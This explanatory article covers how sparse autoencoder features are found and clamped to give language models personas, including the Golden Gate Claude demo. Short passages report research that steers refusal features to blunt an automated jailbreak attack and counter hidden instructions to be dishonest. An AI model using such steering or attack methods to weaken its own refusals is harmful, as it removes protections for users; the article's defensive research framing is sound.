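# Giving a language model a persona by clamping sparse autoencoder features, and why the result is brittle

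## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what is a persona in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Feature clamping changes what the model writes without changing its prompt or its trained weights. It requires a second, much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks the model's internal activity into a very large set of directions. Researchers call these directions features, and many respond to one recognisable concept, such as flattery or a particular bridge. Clamping a feature means holding it at a chosen value while the model runs.

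In the best-known case, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest observed value, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). Other features made it gush with praise or stop talking like an AI assistant. People often describe results like these as giving the model a persona. The results are also brittle, because they depend heavily on the feature, how strongly the researcher activates it and the question the model is then asked. It isn't obvious what a feature or a persona is, and whether "persona" is the right word depends on both.

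### The residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gets a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from this vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the result back to the vector. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns it into a probability for every possible next token. The length of the vector is fixed for a given model. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) lists 2,048 numbers for Qwen3-1.7B and 4,096 for Qwen3-8B.

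A vector of a few thousand numbers therefore has to represent everything the model has worked out about the text so far. Most work on features assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors (the linear representation hypothesis). If this is right, we can measure how strongly a concept is present by projecting the vector onto its direction. We can also add more of the concept by pushing the vector along that direction, which is the idea behind clamping.

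Neurons, the simple units inside each layer that each output a single number, are a poor guide to such directions because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, cite a neuron in an image model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. They also describe one in their own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic, and a researcher learns very little from knowing that one is active.

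### Superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offered an explanation. A space with *n* dimensions has room for at most *n* directions that are all perpendicular to each other. But a network can use far more than *n* directions, with some overlap, because most concepts are absent from most text and so overlapping concepts rarely occur together.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates interference between features with five feature directions in a plane, spaced 72° apart like the corners of a pentagon. If two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, projecting their combined vector onto the first direction gives 1.31 instead of 1, because the cosine of 72° is about 0.31. The extra 0.31 is interference from the second feature. The error is larger for two features that are not neighbours, because the cosine of 144° is about −0.81 and the projection drops to 0.19. A space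 with thousands of dimensions can hold an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, and the interference between any two of them is slight.

How well features can be recovered also depends on how they are read out. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) study the extreme case in which two features share a single dimension. Every linear readout there misses at least half of each feature's variance. A readout that also replaces negative numbers with zero, as an SAE does, recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rarer.

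*Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated superposition in tiny artificial networks, but added that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition, because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with one on-off neuron and four features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the ambiguous neuron even though there is no superposition. Shi and colleagues add that perpendicular features would also make neurons polysemantic if their directions did not line up with the neurons. Polysemantic neurons are therefore a good reason to look for other directions, but a weaker reason to believe any particular explanation of why the neurons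 are polysemantic.

### The sparse autoencoder

Finding those directions is an old mathematical problem called dictionary learning. Given many vectors, the task is to find a large set of directions such that each vector is roughly a sum of a few of them. When there are more directions than dimensions, any one vector can be written in infinitely many ways, so the problem is solvable only because each vector must use few directions. An SAE solves it approximately with little compute, and Bricken and colleagues preferred it partly because it scales to billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might find features that the model itself cannot use.

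In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the input **x** is the residual stream vector at one token, after a rescaling, and *F* is the number of features. The encoder gives each feature *i* an activation:

$$a_i = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i)$$

The dot product measures how well the vector matches $\mathbf{e}_i$, a learned pattern for that feature. The bias $c_i$ sets how good the match must be, and ReLU turns every negative result into zero, so a poor match leaves the feature off. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

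$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + a_1\mathbf{d}_1 + a_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + a_F\mathbf{d}_F$$

Each active feature contributes its own decoder direction, $\mathbf{d}_i$, multiplied by its activation, on top of a learned vector $\mathbf{b}$ that is the same for every token. Whatever differs between **x** and the rebuilt vector is the reconstruction error. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small, on average over many tokens:

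$$L = |\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}|^2 + \lambda\,(a_1|\mathbf{d}_1| + a_2|\mathbf{d}_2| + \dots + a_F|\mathbf{d}_F|)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error (the bars stand for the length of a vector). The second penalizes activation, which pushes most features to zero on most tokens, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error. The penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its feature's decoder vector. Without that factor, training could shrink every activation, lengthen every decoder vector to match, and get the same reconstruction with a smaller penalty. The penalty also shrinks the activations that remain, so the SAE systematically underestimates how strongly a feature is present, which Templeton and colleagues think does significant harm.

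Two variants are common in later work. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero, which makes the sparsity penalty unnecessary. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, sets activations below it to zero, and leaves those above it unchanged.

The loss rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction. It has no term for meaning, and the hope is that training will still produce features people can understand. It also has no term for how the features affect the model's output. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because those effects can then be used as an independent check. When a researcher clamps a feature and the expected behaviour follows, it is not because the autoencoder was trained to produce that result.

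### The features of Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. Up to a third of what was going on at that layer therefore lay outside the features. Many features also did nothing. Over a sample of ten million tokens, about 2% of the smallest SAE's features never switched on, against 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which leaves about 12 million live features there. (The two figures of 65% have nothing to do with each other.)

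The live features could be very specific. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are essentially all on references to the bridge, in several languages and even in images, although the team trained the SAE only on text. The feature activates more weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions. For 82% of the features the team checked in the smallest SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3, so these features were not just copies of single neurons.

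The features were far from complete, though. Sonnet can list every London borough, yet the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. A researcher who wants to clamp a concept may find no feature for it, or that a bigger SAE has split it into several narrower features.

Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether features are parts of the model or just a handy description of it. A survey by Shi and colleagues cites a 2026 result in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a feature. Interventions such as clamping come closer to testing whether it does, which is a large part of their appeal.

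Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so most later experiments use open models and SAEs that anyone can download.

| Suite | Models | What the SAEs read |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 family | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3 family | The same |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | The same |
| Goodfire (2025) | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | One layer in each model (19 and 50) |
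| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual stream, every layer |

The two main parts of a layer are attention and the MLP, which contains the neurons. One difference between the suites that matters for clamping is how they trade sparsity against accuracy. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a Gemma Scope SAE on an early layer of Gemma-2-2B left about 23% of the variance unexplained with 38 features active per token, while a companion SAE with 76 active features left about 19% unexplained. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* gives averages of 121 active features for the 70B model and 91 for the 8B model. *Qwen-Scope* uses the TopK rule with *k* set to 50 or 100.

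SAEs also differ in the model and the text they are trained on. With one exception, Qwen-Scope's SAEs come from base models, which have not been trained as assistants. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models instead, on the grounds that these are closer to what people use. Goodfire trained an SAE on real chatbot conversations, while the training data for the Sonnet SAEs included no text in Claude's chat format. This hardly matters for a feature that represents a bridge, but it might for features related to the assistant's character, because that character belongs to the trained chat model and appears in chats.

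### Many speakers and one assistant

"Persona" is a looser term than "feature". *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the term as vague and proposes defining it as the characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Under this definition, someone who writes stiffly at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because they adapt to each situation in a consistent way. Much of what clamping produces may not meet this fairly demanding standard.

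Language models acquire personas through training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict a vast amount of text by all sorts of people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a short story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. It has to do the same for the people in a forum thread, or for Barack Obama when it continues one of his speeches. A model that predicts such text well is a bit like an author who can write a great many characters.

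An assistant is then one more character. Developers format the text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's lines. Even a base model can do this imperfectly if the prompt opens with sample conversations (one early attempt used fourteen). The second stage, post-training, adjusts the model so that those lines become helpful, accurate and harmless. This produces the assistant persona, the character that a chat model plays unless something shifts it to another. Marks and colleagues distinguish the character from the network that produces it. They readily discuss the Assistant's beliefs and goals, as one would David's, but are much warier of attributing beliefs and goals to the network. They credit the general idea to earlier writers, going back to 2022.

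There is decent evidence that the assistant persona develops from characters the model learned in pretraining. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and averaged the internal activity for each role. These averages varied most along an axis from fantastical characters to evaluators and consultants, and the default assistant was almost at the consultants' end. When the team pushed the activity of two base models in the assistant's direction, the models' descriptions of their own jobs shifted towards supportive and professional roles such as therapist.

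Post-training may do more than select and refine an existing persona. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models that absorbed traits from human characters in stories used for further training, which fits the persona account. But some of those traits were arbitrary quirks, like bringing up crows after an unrelated trigger, and it is hard to imagine a pretraining character who would have them. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) notes that post-trained models, unlike base models, can recognise when they are producing the text themselves. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) notes that if the assistant were just another persona, its preferences should show up only in its own turns, and studies a bias that appears in the user's turn. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. For clamping, it is enough that a chat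 model has a default character, that the same network can produce others, and that they share at least some internal machinery with the default.

### Four things people call "adopting a persona"

Templeton and colleagues give an example of each of the four effects that people tend to call by this one name. The multiples in the table are of the feature's highest observed activation.

| Effect | Example in Claude 3 Sonnet | A way to test for it |
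|---|---|---|
| The model brings up a subject everywhere | Transit infrastructure feature at 5×: it mentions a bridge where it otherwise would not | Look for the subject in answers to unrelated requests |
| The model claims to be something | Golden Gate Bridge feature at 10×: it identifies itself as the bridge | Ask who or what it is |
| The model shifts in a trait | Sycophantic praise feature at 5×: it heaps praise on a user who claims to have invented a common saying | Rate the trait over many ordinary requests |
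| The model drops the assistant persona | Feature for dialogue and assistants at −2×: it answers more like a human | Check whether it still presents itself as an AI |

A model's traits can change while it still identifies itself the same way. For example, it can become a flatterer and still say, if asked, that it is an AI made by Anthropic. Lu and colleagues used this distinction to score role-play. They labelled a response "somewhat" role-playing if the model showed attributes of the role but still identified as an AI, and "fully" role-playing only if it took on the role without mentioning that it was an AI.

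A single intervention can also both remove the assistant persona and make the model claim to be somebody else. Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B to act as a debugger and asked for its name, and it replied that it was Qwen, a language model. After they pushed its activations away from the assistant end of their axis (by adding a multiple of a direction, with no SAE involved), it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. *Many Are My Names* (2026) describes SAE features with the reverse effect, which bring the assistant into the middle of a role-play, where it replaces the character who had been speaking.

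The subject and the claim are the hardest pair to tell apart. If a clamp pulls every topic towards the Golden Gate Bridge, a question about the model's own body will produce a sentence that mentions both the model and the bridge, and the most likely such sentence may well be "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". That answer could equally reflect a changed self-description or the same intrusion that puts bridges into cake recipes. One transcript cannot show which, and each example in the table is a single demonstration with no count of how often the effect appeared. Telling the two apart requires asking many questions, some about the model and some about unrelated topics, and checking whether the claim persists across them.

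## How is a feature found and clamped?

Researchers don't choose in advance what an SAE's features will represent, so to make a model flattering or have it talk about bridges, they first have to search for a suitable feature. Clamping the feature takes one line of arithmetic, but the details vary so much between research teams that their numbers are hard to compare.

### Finding a candidate

The simplest way to find a feature is to run a single prompt containing the concept through the model and look up which features are most active on the relevant token. Templeton and colleagues did this for the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". The five strongest features responded to the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. All five are plausible candidates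 for clamping, but there is no reason to expect each to produce the same behaviour.

The strongest features often have little to do with the concept and respond to punctuation or syntax instead. Researchers filter these out by using sets of prompts and keeping only the features that are active on every prompt with the concept and inactive on similar prompts without it. The choice of comparison prompts matters a lot. To find features related to how Sonnet represents itself, the team asked it a range of questions about itself, then discarded any feature that was also active for a weather question in the same format.

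With more text, researchers can rank features instead of filtering them. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) looked for the features behind a philosophical vocabulary that Qwen3-1.7B tends to use when asked what fascinates it. They collected a hundred answers to each of twenty such questions and to each of twenty practical requests, such as requests for recipes. A feature scored well if it was more active in the philosophical answers than in either the practical answers or the answers to the same introspective questions that lacked the vocabulary. The second comparison is meant to penalize features that merely respond to being asked a personal question.

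Any such search produces a list of numbered features, and someone still has to work out what each one responds to. Researchers usually collect the texts that activate a feature most (Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top twenty) and have a language model write a short label. A second language model can check the label, as in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), where it tries to predict the feature's activations on example texts from the label alone. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activations of each of four hand-picked features fitted the feature's description. The strong activations fitted very well and the weak ones less so.

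Labels can also come from people. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They measured the share of each post's tokens on which a feature was active, and matched the feature to a tag if a high share predicted that tag well. Both kinds of label describe when a feature is active, but a feature can be reliably active on a topic and still have little influence on what the model writes.

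Attribution comes closer to measuring influence. The researcher picks two possible next tokens and computes how the difference between their scores would change if each number in the residual stream vector changed slightly. This gives a vector of sensitivities, the gradient **g**. For a feature with activation *f* and decoder direction **d**,

$$\text{attribution} = f\,(\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{d})$$

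Attribution approximates how much of the score difference would disappear with the feature switched off. Measuring the exact effect requires setting the feature to zero and rerunning the model, once for every feature at every token. Templeton and colleagues computed both the approximation and the exact effect for two prompts. Attribution correlated with the exact effect at about 0.81, compared with 0.12 for activation alone. One of the prompts asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five that mattered most for the answer "Sacramento", but they ranked only 97th and 70th by activation. The team calls this example somewhat cherry-picked.

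The attribution formula limits its use for clamping in two ways. Attribution is zero for any feature that is off, so a prompt about cake will never lead a researcher to the bridge feature. It also relies on a gradient, which describes the effect of small changes, while clamping a feature at ten times its maximum is a very large change. High attribution is therefore a good reason to try a feature, but weak evidence of what a strong clamp will do.

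Researchers can also start from a known feature and look at its neighbours, the features whose decoder directions have a high cosine similarity to its own (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and one for the Isle of Skye much further away. Checking neighbours is useful because larger SAEs tend to split a concept into several features. San Francisco had one feature in the smallest Sonnet SAE, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, so researchers who stop at the best match may find only part of the concept.

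*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) describes a selection rule that takes the highest-ranked features and adds their nearest neighbours at reduced strength. On Gemma-2-2B, the benefit depended on the ranking method. In a test of making text less toxic, adding the neighbours raised the success rate from 71.3% to 75.5% with one method but left it at 73.8% with another.

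The search for a feature often ends in trial and error. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) asked Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, how to make a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. To see which of them produced refusals, the team set their activations to 12 and tested the model on 250 questions, then chose the feature with the strongest and most consistent effect. Another feature active during the same refusal made the model bring up Western philosophy in unrelated answers when amplified. Being active during a refusal is therefore fairly weak evidence that a feature causes refusals.

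### The clamp, step by step

Suppose the search has produced a feature with activation *f* at the current token and decoder direction **d**, and the researcher wants to hold it at the value *c*. Write SAE(**x**) for the vector that the SAE rebuilds from **x**. The procedure that Templeton and colleagues used, which Jørgensen and Hansen adopted, goes as follows:

1. Run the model up to the layer that the SAE reads, and take the residual stream vector **x**.
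2. Run the SAE on **x** to get the feature activations, the rebuilt vector SAE(**x**) and the reconstruction error, **x** − SAE(**x**).
3. Replace *f* with *c*, leave every other feature activation alone, and decode again.
4. Add the error back and put the result, **x**′, in the place of **x**.
5. Run the remaining layers on **x**′.

The model then predicts the next token as usual, and the procedure repeats for each new token.

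Most of this cancels out. By definition,

$$\mathbf{x} = \text{SAE}(\mathbf{x}) + \text{error}$$

The feature contributes *f***d** to the rebuilt vector. Step 3 removes that contribution and puts in *c***d**, so the new reconstruction is SAE(**x**) + (*c* − *f*)**d**. Adding the error gives

$$\mathbf{x}' = \text{SAE}(\mathbf{x}) + (c - f)\,\mathbf{d} + \text{error} = \mathbf{x} + (c - f)\,\mathbf{d}$$

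A clamp therefore moves the model's activations along one direction, and at run time the SAE is used only to compute *f*, which determines how far they move.

If the feature is off, *f* is zero and the clamp adds *c***d**, just as additive steering does at strength *c*. If *f* already equals *c*, the clamp changes nothing, and if *f* is above *c*, the clamp lowers it to *c*. Additive steering adds the same amount whatever the value of *f*.

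How much clamping differs from adding a fixed amount of the feature to every token depends on *c*. Clamping the bridge feature at ten times its maximum adds ten maxima to a token in a cake recipe, where the feature is inactive, and nine to a token where the feature is already at its maximum. Adding ten maxima to every token would be nearly the same intervention. The difference is much larger at *c* = 0, where clamping removes the feature wherever it is present and leaves all other tokens unchanged, which no fixed addition can do.

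*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both operations on two Gemma 2 models. Clamping to a multiple of the maximum did worse on average than adding the decoder direction, although it did better on the 9B model than on the 2B one. Treating the clamp value only as a minimum made no significant difference. The two operations are identical wherever the feature is off, so the gap in performance probably doesn't reflect a deep difference between them. The choice of strengths could easily matter more.

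"Clamping one feature" is also slightly misleading, because the clamp fixes one number in the reconstruction but doesn't hold the model's other features in place. Running the SAE again on **x**′ would generally not give *c* for the clamped feature, because the feature's encoder pattern differs from its decoder direction **d**. Any other feature whose encoder pattern overlaps with **d** would shift too.

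### A worked example

As a small example, suppose the residual stream has only three numbers, **x** = (1, 2, 2), which has length 3. The feature's decoder direction is **d** = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. The feature's current activation is 0.5, and its highest observed activation is 2.

Clamping the feature to 2 adds (2 − 0.5)**d** = 1.5**d** = (0.9, 1.2, 0) to the original vector, giving (1.9, 3.2, 2). Clamping it to 20, ten times the maximum, adds 19.5**d** = (11.7, 15.6, 0), giving (12.7, 17.6, 2). The table also includes two lower values.

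| Clamp value | Multiple of maximum | New vector | Length | Cosine with **x** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −2× | (−1.7, −1.6, 2) | 3.1 | −0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | (0.7, 1.6, 2) | 2.7 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1× | (1.9, 3.2, 2) | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 10× | (12.7, 17.6, 2) | 21.8 | 0.79 |

At the feature's natural maximum, the vector gets about 40% longer and barely changes direction. At ten times the maximum, its length grows from 3 to 21.8, about seven times the original. The third number is still 2, because **d** has no component there. But transformers normally rescale the vector before each layer processes it, so whatever the third number represented reaches the later layers at about a seventh of its former size.

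The same push would change the direction of **x** more in a real model than the cosine of 0.79 suggests, because **x** already points largely along **d** in this example. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the two will often be close to perpendicular, and a push of 19.5 would then leave a cosine of about 0.15.

Researchers need both measures. The negative clamp, for example, hardly changes the vector's length but turns it by more than 90 degrees.

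### Why published strengths are hard to compare

Four studies illustrate how much the basic set-up varies.

| Study | Model and layer | Operation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | Clamp | Typically −10 to 10 times the feature's maximum |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Phi-3 Mini, layer 6 | Clamp | Activation of 10 or 12 |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Gemma-2-9B, layers 17 and 32 | Clamp | Activation of 100 to 575, chosen for each feature |
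| Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen | Qwen3-1.7B, layer 20 | Add | −1,000 to 1,000 times a direction of length 1 |

The unit of strength causes the most confusion, because a raw activation value can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the model's residual stream, which varies widely between models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an average residual vector length of about 1,577 for Qwen3-1.7B, 772 for Gemma-2-2B and 35 for Llama-3.1-8B, at the layers they steered. A steering vector of length 12 would be under 1% of the average length in Qwen and about a third of it in Llama. They adjusted the maximum strength for each model, to 1,000, 400 and 10 respectively. These limits are about 63%, 52% and 29% of the average length, so the ranges still differed in relative terms.

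Using the average length as the unit is also complicated, because a vector's length depends on the token. On Qwen the average was about 1,577 over the prompt but only about 840 over the reply, so a strength of 1,000 is less than two-thirds of the average length during the prompt but exceeds it during the reply.

Setting the clamp as a multiple of the feature's maximum activation avoids the problem of scale, but that maximum depends on the texts used to measure it. Adding texts can raise the maximum but never lower it. Templeton and colleagues took their maxima from the SAE's training data, and Wu and colleagues took theirs from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features. Even in these units, the strength that Templeton and colleagues needed for an interesting effect varied from one feature to the next.

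A second choice is what to do with the reconstruction error. All the clamping studies in the table add it back. O'Brien and colleagues describe this as optional, and without it the later layers receive

$$\mathbf{x}' = \text{SAE}(\mathbf{x}) + (c - f)\,\mathbf{d}$$

Without the error term, the result differs from **x** even when *c* equals *f*. In the worked example, suppose the SAE had reconstructed (1, 2, 2) as (1.1, 1.8, 1.5). Dropping the error would cut the third number from 2 to 1.5 at every strength, although the feature has no effect on that number. For the Sonnet SAEs, the error could be up to a third of the variance. A study that drops the error should compare its clamped model with the same model running on unclamped reconstructions. Using the original model as the baseline would attribute damage caused by the SAE to the feature.

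It also matters which tokens the researcher steers. Templeton and colleagues clamp at every token, and Jørgensen and Hansen include even the marker that opens the text. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* steers only while the model generates its reply. The best evidence on how much this choice matters comes from steering with directions other than SAE features. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B hidden instructions to be dishonest or dismissive, and steered it toward honesty or compassion. Scores for both traits peaked at about 80 when every token was steered, but when only the reply was steered, honesty peaked at about 50 and compassion at about 65. The proposed explanation is that steering the prompt weakens the bad instructions before the model starts to answer.

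The range of usable strengths depends on how many tokens are steered. For a Gemma model, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports maximum factors of 3 for all tokens, 5 for all prompt tokens, and 50 for either the reply alone or the last prompt token alone. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) studies steering over a short span that begins at the last prompt token. The idea is that early steering, like a prompt, can keep affecting later text through the text and representations it has already changed.

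The choice of layer is not very principled. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle of Sonnet because they expected abstract features there. O'Brien and colleagues chose layer 6 because their SAE had by far the lowest training loss at that layer, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe one of their two layers as an arbitrary choice. Each layer normally has its own SAE with its own features, so moving a clamp to another layer means finding a new feature, which may not have the same effect even if its label matches.

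An SAE never produces a negative activation, so clamping a feature to −2 times its maximum adds something to the reconstruction that the SAE could not have produced. Clamping to zero tests what the model does without the feature, while a negative clamp pushes the model in the opposite direction, which does not necessarily represent the opposite concept. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen call a push of −500 "suppression", which is reasonable as long as readers don't take it to mean switching the feature off.

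A study can steer one feature or several at once. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added three directions together, each at strength −500. Their sum is about 1.91 times as long as a single direction, so the total push was about 955, close to that of one feature at −1,000. If the pushes were not similar in size, a joint effect could simply come from a bigger push.

Liu and colleagues tested sets of 100 to 1,500 features and found that success rose quickly as the sets grew, then levelled off or fell. In another test, they kept the 50 highest-ranked features and drew 50 more at random from the next hundred. Some of the 32 resulting sets did better than the top 100, so the usual rankings are only a rough guide to which features work well together.

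Two variants limit when steering takes effect. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses multiplicative steering on an image model, which scales up features that are already active and so cannot turn on one that is off. For refusals, O'Brien and colleagues propose conditional steering, which would apply the clamp only when a separate classifier flags the prompt.

### Why useful clamps lie outside the natural range

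Templeton and colleagues found that they typically had to clamp a feature beyond its maximum value in the SAE's training data to see interesting effects. For example, they clamped a feature for internal conflict to 2 times its maximum and one for hatred and slurs to 20 times. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

The bridge feature reaches its normal maximum when the model reads about the bridge, but clamping it to that value isn't enough to make the model write about the bridge. The team suspects this is because the clamp changes only one feature at a time. In ordinary text, a feature tends to be active along with several related ones. In the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge", for example, at least five related features are active on a single word. A clamp during a conversation about cake turns on one of them and leaves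 the others as they are, so that one may have to be far above its normal level to make up for the rest.

This explanation is plausible, but Templeton and colleagues only suspect it. If it is right, clamping a group of related features at values they normally reach should work where clamping one feature at its own maximum does not. An experiment by O'Brien and colleagues gives this some support. When they clamped a single refusal feature, Phi-3 Mini's answers mostly began to change above a value of 10. When they clamped two refusal features together, a value of 4 cut the success rate of an automated attack from 54% to 13%, and a value of 6 cut it to about 3%.

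This is suggestive but not a clean test. The attack may be unusually easy to counter with refusal features because it works by adding text optimized to stop the model from refusing. Clamping two features at 4 is also a larger total intervention than clamping one at 4, which may explain part of the gain.

The sparsity penalty may also contribute, because it shrinks activations. The highest observed activation is then lower than the true one, so "ten times the maximum" overstates how far the clamp is outside the natural range. But only severe shrinkage would account for a factor of ten. A better test would clamp the related features together at their natural values and compare the result with a single-feature clamp that moves the residual stream by the same distance.

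## What happened when the Golden Gate Bridge feature was clamped, and can it be repeated?

Anthropic published its work on Claude 3 Sonnet's features on 21 May 2024. Two days later it let the public talk to a version of the model with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. The researchers had checked fairly carefully what the feature responds to, but they published much less about what clamping it does. Most of what we know about that comes from users' screenshots and a later attempt to repeat the experiment on an open model.

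### How well the feature tracks the bridge

Templeton and colleagues wanted to show that the bridge is present in the text when the feature is active, and that changing the feature's activation changes the model's behaviour in a relevant way. Their evidence for the first claim is that Claude 3 Opus graded the feature's strong activations favourably. The top grade meant that the feature "cleanly identifies the activating text".

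This grading starts from texts on which the feature is active, so it can't reveal mentions of the bridge that the feature misses. The team found these misses hard to measure rigorously, partly because generating an unbiased sample of text about a concept is difficult. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, and removed any English in brackets. The bridge feature had a higher average activation than any other feature on every sentence.

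They also showed the model a picture of the bridge. Some features respond to almost any image, so the team discarded those that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. Of the remaining features, the bridge feature was the strongest, followed by two that respond to San Francisco places and phone numbers.

A feature that only matched the English words "Golden Gate" would have failed both checks, so this one probably detects the bridge itself. The clamp was meant to test a separate question, whether the model uses the feature in the way its label suggests.

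### The bridge clamp and the transit clamp

The team tested its clamps on ordinary chat prompts. In one example from Anthropic's summary of the research, Claude was asked about its physical form. It would normally reply that it has none because it is an AI model. With the bridge feature amplified, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge… my physical form is the iconic bridge itself". In the paper, the model identified itself as the bridge when the feature was clamped to 10 times its highest observed activation.

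For contrast, the team clamped a feature for transit infrastructure at 5 times its maximum. This feature responds strongly to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. Clamping it made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

The two clamps differed in strength, and the features came from different SAEs (the largest and the smallest of the three), so we can't conclude from these results that a feature for one particular object gives the model an identity while a feature for a broad category only changes the subject. A fair comparison would require clamping both features at several strengths and asking the same questions each time.

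Templeton and colleagues call their steering results compelling evidence that their interpretations match how the model uses the features. They have a point, because they worked out what each feature meant from texts where it was active, then tested a prediction that could have failed by intervening in conversations where it was inactive. But the prediction was loose. Any answer that mentioned a bridge would have counted as a success, and the label "Golden Gate Bridge" doesn't imply that the model will claim to *be* the bridge.

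### Twenty-four hours of Golden Gate Claude

Anthropic put the demo online on 23 May and withdrew it after 24 hours. Its announcement, *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), gave a few examples of what to expect. If asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. If asked for a love story, it would write about a car that can't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. If asked what it imagined it looked like, it would probably say the bridge.

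In its announcement, Anthropic distinguished the demo from play-acting, from a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) and from fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new data. It called the demo "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. The edit is precise in that a clamp moves the activations along a single direction, but a large push along that direction shrinks everything else that the later layers receive, so "surgical" is a poor description of the result. Anthropic also warned that the model might behave in unexpected and even jarring ways.

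In a blog post also called *Golden Gate Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison reported asking the model to name a pet pelican. The first suggestion was "Golden Gate", with the explanation that it suited the bird's striking orange colour and beautiful suspension cables. A recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels included instructions to wipe away any fog and pour the chocolate over the "bridge/brick combination", which would remain open to pedestrians. The model still produced the list of names and the recipe he asked for, but much of the content was about bridges.

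Another user complained that the clamp "breaks the model too much", saying that it misread questions as well as drifting towards the bridge, and wished for a slider to set the clamp value. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the comment in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, a review of the research and its reception. Misreading is unsurprising if the demo clamped the feature at every token, as the paper's experiments did, because the feature would be at an extreme value while the model processed the question as well as while it wrote the answer.

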